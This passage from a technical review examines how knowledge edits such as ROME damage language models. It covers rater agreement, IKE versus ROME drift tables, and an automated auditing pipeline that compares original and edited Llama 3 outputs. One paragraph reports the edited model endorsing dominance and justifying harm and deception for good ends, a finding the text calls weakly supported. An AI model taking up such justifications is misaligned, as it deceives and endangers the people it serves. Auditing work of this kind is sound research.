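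Agreement also varied a lot between questions. It was 0.55 on whether the edit showed, 0.21 on factual consistency, which is the measure that matters for locality, and practically zero on whether the articles contradicted themselves or each other. The published scores for internal consistency therefore deserve little weight.

The trained raters' agreement with the students was 0.62 overall and 0.45 on factual consistency, higher than the students' agreement with one another. This is possible because a model can learn what raters have in common. But the paper attributes the 0.62 both to a version tested on ratings held back from its training and to the version behind the main results, which had seen all the human ratings. If the figure came from the second version, it would partly measure memorisation. The safer figure is the 0.45 overall reached by a version trained only on GPT-4's ratings.

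The drop under ROME doesn't depend on one rater, though. GPT-3.5, with no training on the task, gave the Llama-2-7b-chat subject articles 5.7 before editing and 3.3 after ROME edits. Its scores are generally higher, and they drop further. The students also rated ROME's articles as less factually consistent than the unedited model's.

The evidence for the classifier is stronger. Its task is narrower, and four of the paper's authors reached an agreement of about 0.65 when they labelled 726 pairs of article and statement. The classifier matched 85% of the labels held back from training. For a new test of this kind, counting contradicted statements seems more useful than running another survey.

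### How much of the drift is wanted?

Rosati and colleagues concede that some drift may be desirable, since a false edit ought to change other facts too. But for the edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the survey instructions use an article that places the Champ de Mars in Rome as the example of both a top rating for reflecting the edit and a bottom rating for keeping the old facts. A model that follows the edit through consistently therefore loses points on the second rating.

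So the fall from 3.5 to 1.9 can't all count as damage. The ZsRE edits help to divide it up, because the team made each one in two versions, one that replaced a true fact with a false one and one that replaced a false fact with a true one. These are the ratings for Llama-2-7b-chat:

| Edits | Editor | New fact shows in subject article | Old facts hold, subject article | Old facts hold, linked article |
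|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | none | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| False | IKE | 5.4 | 2.9 | 4.1 |
| False | ROME | 5.3 | 1.9 | 3.2 |
| True | IKE | 6.5 | 3.5 | 5.2 |
| True | ROME | 5.4 | 2.4 | 4.5 |

The false facts appeared about equally strongly in the articles with IKE and ROME, scoring 5.4 and 5.3. Factual consistency in the subject articles fell by 0.3 points with IKE and 1.3 with ROME. If the false edits themselves required a large loss, IKE should have shown one too, so most of ROME's drop on these edits is damage beyond what the edits required.

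With true edits, ROME also lowered the rating of the subject articles from 3.2 to 2.4, even though a true fact has no false consequences. The rating of the linked articles rose from 4.1 to 4.5, so the evidence of damage there depends on the false edits.

However, the protocol checks only one linked article per edit, always about the closest entity available, and tests one edit at a time. It does not examine text on subjects far from the edit.

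### Letting a model look for the differences

A survey can only ask about the kinds of damage that its designers thought of. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, built an auditing pipeline that starts without such a list. It compares an original model with a modified one in five steps:

1. Sort a large bank of prompts into groups on similar topics.
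2. Have both models answer the same prompts freely, in up to 112 tokens.
3. For each group, show 20 answers from each model to a strong language model (GPT-5), which describes in words how the two sets differ. This description is the hypothesis.
4. Give the hypothesis to a second, cheaper model together with one new answer from the same group, without saying which model wrote it. The judge scores from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the original model's description. Repeat this for many answers.
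5. Keep the hypothesis only if the scores separate the two models better than chance, after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested.

The fourth step distinguishes the method from asking a model for its impressions. GPT-5 can always find some difference between two sets of texts. A difference that exists only in those 40 answers won't help the judge with new answers, because those come from prompts that weren't used to write the hypothesis.

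The AUC measures how well a hypothesis separates the two models' answers. It is the probability that a random answer from the original model scores higher than a random answer from the modified one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

The correction in the last step is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. If 135 hypotheses were all empty and each faced an ordinary 5% test, about seven would pass by luck. The procedure instead sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest i for which

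p₍ᵢ₎ ≤ (i / 135) × 0.05

It accepts that hypothesis and all those with smaller p-values. On average, no more than 5% of the accepted hypotheses should then be false discoveries.

Pope and colleagues first checked that the pipeline could recover a known difference. They gave one copy of a Gemini model a hidden instruction to answer as, for example, a Hindu or a narcissist, and audited it against a copy without the instruction. In all 144 runs, covering 36 personas, at least one validated hypothesis from an unrelated group of prompts identified the persona. These differences were blatant, with an average AUC of 0.94, so we learn little from this check about whether the pipeline would detect a subtle edit.

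### Ten edits to Llama 3

In the knowledge-editing case, the original model was the 8-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3. Pope and colleagues used ROME to make ten ZsRE edits to it, one after another. The edits gave it new answers to questions such as where Abel Seyler lived when he died (Tirana) and when the Kh-58 entered service (1980). Accuracy on the edited questions rose from 36% to 98%. After the edits, locality on neighbouring subjects averaged 80%, and five of the ten edits scored 100%.

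None of the audit's three prompt banks was designed around these facts. Persona contains statements that express 135 traits and views, from agreeableness to a wish for power, and asks whether the model would say them. BOLD consists of the openings of Wikipedia sentences, mostly about people and groups. TruthfulQA asks questions that invite common misconceptions. The results are averages over three runs, with 200 judged answers per hypothesis:

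| Prompt bank | Hypotheses | Validated | Average AUC of validated hypotheses | Same, on other groups of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | 135 | 41 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| BOLD | 50 | 37 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| TruthfulQA | 15 | 13 | 0.71 | 0.68 |

The usual way to score Persona is to compare the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token. By that measure, the edit had almost no effect, shifting the probability of agreement by an average of 1.5 percentage points per category. The size of the shift was unrelated to how well the two models could be told apart by their free answers.

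The free answers showed three recurring changes. The edited model often turned a prompt into a questionnaire, with rating scales, diagnostic labels or answer keys. It drifted into politics and human rights in Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, whatever the prompt was about. It was also more likely to endorse dominance, or to justify harm and deception as means to a good end.

The most striking hypothesis came from BOLD prompts about actors. The original model wrote about their film and television roles, though it got some details wrong. The edited model repeatedly described them as exiles, political prisoners or winners of human-rights awards. This hypothesis had an AUC of 0.88 on new answers from the same group, but only 0.56 on other groups.

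The strongest argument for reading what the edited model writes is that it can reveal side effects nobody would have written a test for, such as this one from an edit about Abel Seyler.

### How much the audit proves

An AUC of 0.63 sounds feeble, and it means that one answer is poor evidence of which model wrote it. But an average AUC can hide a mixture. If a fraction f of the edited model's answers are unmistakable and the rest look just like the original's, then

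AUC = f + (1 − f) × 0.5 = 0.5 + f/2

and an AUC of 0.63 corresponds to f = 0.26. A quarter of the answers could be plainly odd. Over 112 tokens, that takes an extra chance of only about 0.27% per token of going astray. A yes-or-no probability would hardly register it.

The paper didn't include the obvious null control, a run in which both sets of answers came from the same model. The closest thing is another case in the paper, a Llama-2 model trained to forget Harry Potter. On Persona, none of its 135 hypotheses passed in any of the three runs, although each was tested on twice as many judged answers as in the editing case. The pipeline evidently doesn't produce dozens of discoveries from every pair of models. A better control for editing would be a weight change of the same size in a random direction, since that would show which differences are specific to these ten facts.

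The same Harry Potter case shows how much the findings depend on the prompts. The Persona prompts revealed nothing, but the BOLD prompts yielded ten validated hypotheses about vaguer and less accurate completions. An audit that finds no side effects therefore applies only to the prompts it used.

Results also depend on the judge. The average number of validated editing hypotheses per prompt bank was 29 with the Qwen model used in the main runs, but 14 and 17 with the other two judges that Pope and colleagues tried. In separate Persona runs with the Gemini judge, between 9 and 29 of the 135 hypotheses passed, depending on the settings. Even with the Qwen judge, the Persona count had a standard deviation of 12 across the three runs. Editing changed the model more than unlearning did under every judge, so the evidence that side effects exist is much stronger than the evidence for how many there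 are.

A validated hypothesis can also be partly wrong. Each one combines several claims in a paragraph, and the judge may succeed by using just one of them. This matters most for the ethical drift. For example, a hypothesis might describe the edited model as fond of rating scales and willing to deceive. If the judge can identify the model from the scales alone, the hypothesis passes even if the claim about deception is false. The four examples about power, escape and deception that Pope and colleagues print have AUCs between 0.58 and 0.61, close to the lowest value that could pass, and near 0.5 on other groups of prompts. The list of themes is GPT-5's summary and was not itself tested. The findings about questionnaires and Soviet politics are well supported, but the claim that ten trivia edits made a model less ethical is not yet well supported.

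Auditing one edited model costs about $20 in calls to outside models, or ten cents for each of the 200 hypotheses, plus the computing needed to generate the answers. But studies of editors typically test thousands of edits separately, and auditing 2,000 edited models this way would cost about $40,000. The method therefore suits a final check on a model that somebody intends to release.

### ROME, the number of edits or the wording?

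The audit covers one editor and one list of ten edits, so it leaves open what caused the drift. Pope and colleagues trace the political themes to the content of the edits. One edit involved Tirana, the capital of Albania, and another had Tajikistan, a former Soviet republic, as its new object. But Belarus, one of the places the edited model mentions most, was in none of the edits. If the edits caused the drift, they must have made a whole range of related topics more likely, not just the words they contained. The effect would also have to be selective, because two other edits had American universities as their new objects and no theme about universities emerged.

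Pope and colleagues suspect that the edited model writes questionnaires because the edit prompts are all short questions with short answers. That is plausible but incomplete, because none of the ten edit prompts contains a rating scale or a list of options. The Persona prompts, which ask whether the model would say a given statement, look more like a survey. They may have supplied part of the format, with the edits making the model more inclined to follow it. But Persona's wording can't be the full explanation, because BOLD prompts also produced questionnaires.

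Even ten edits may do more damage than one. *Latent Knowledge Scalpel* reports ROME's locality on ZsRE with Llama-2-7B as 59.2 after one edit, 26.0 after ten and 10.3 after a hundred. MEMIT's figures for the same numbers of edits are 52.8, 48.0 and 30.0. Ten edits greatly reduced locality with ROME but not with MEMIT, which suggests that the harm comes from using ROME repeatedly.

A software fault might also explain the drift that Pope and colleagues found. The original ROME code calculated its keys inconsistently, so Yang and colleagues used a corrected version. Pope and colleagues cite only the original method. Theory predicts much less drift than they found, because none of their prompts was chosen to mention an edited subject and ROME's effect at other tokens should be small. With a similarity ratio of 0.02 for each edit, ten edits would add at most a fifth of one edit vector, even if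 all pointed the same way. Either the ratios or the vectors were unusually large in this model, or something else went wrong.

A small experiment could distinguish between these explanations. It would compare one edit with ten, corrected ROME with MEMIT, and questions with plain statements, which would require eight edited models and about $160 in calls to outside models. Replacing Tirana and Tajikistan in the edits with places in South America would test whether the edits' content matters. If the edited models then described the actors as South American dissidents, the edits would be the cause.
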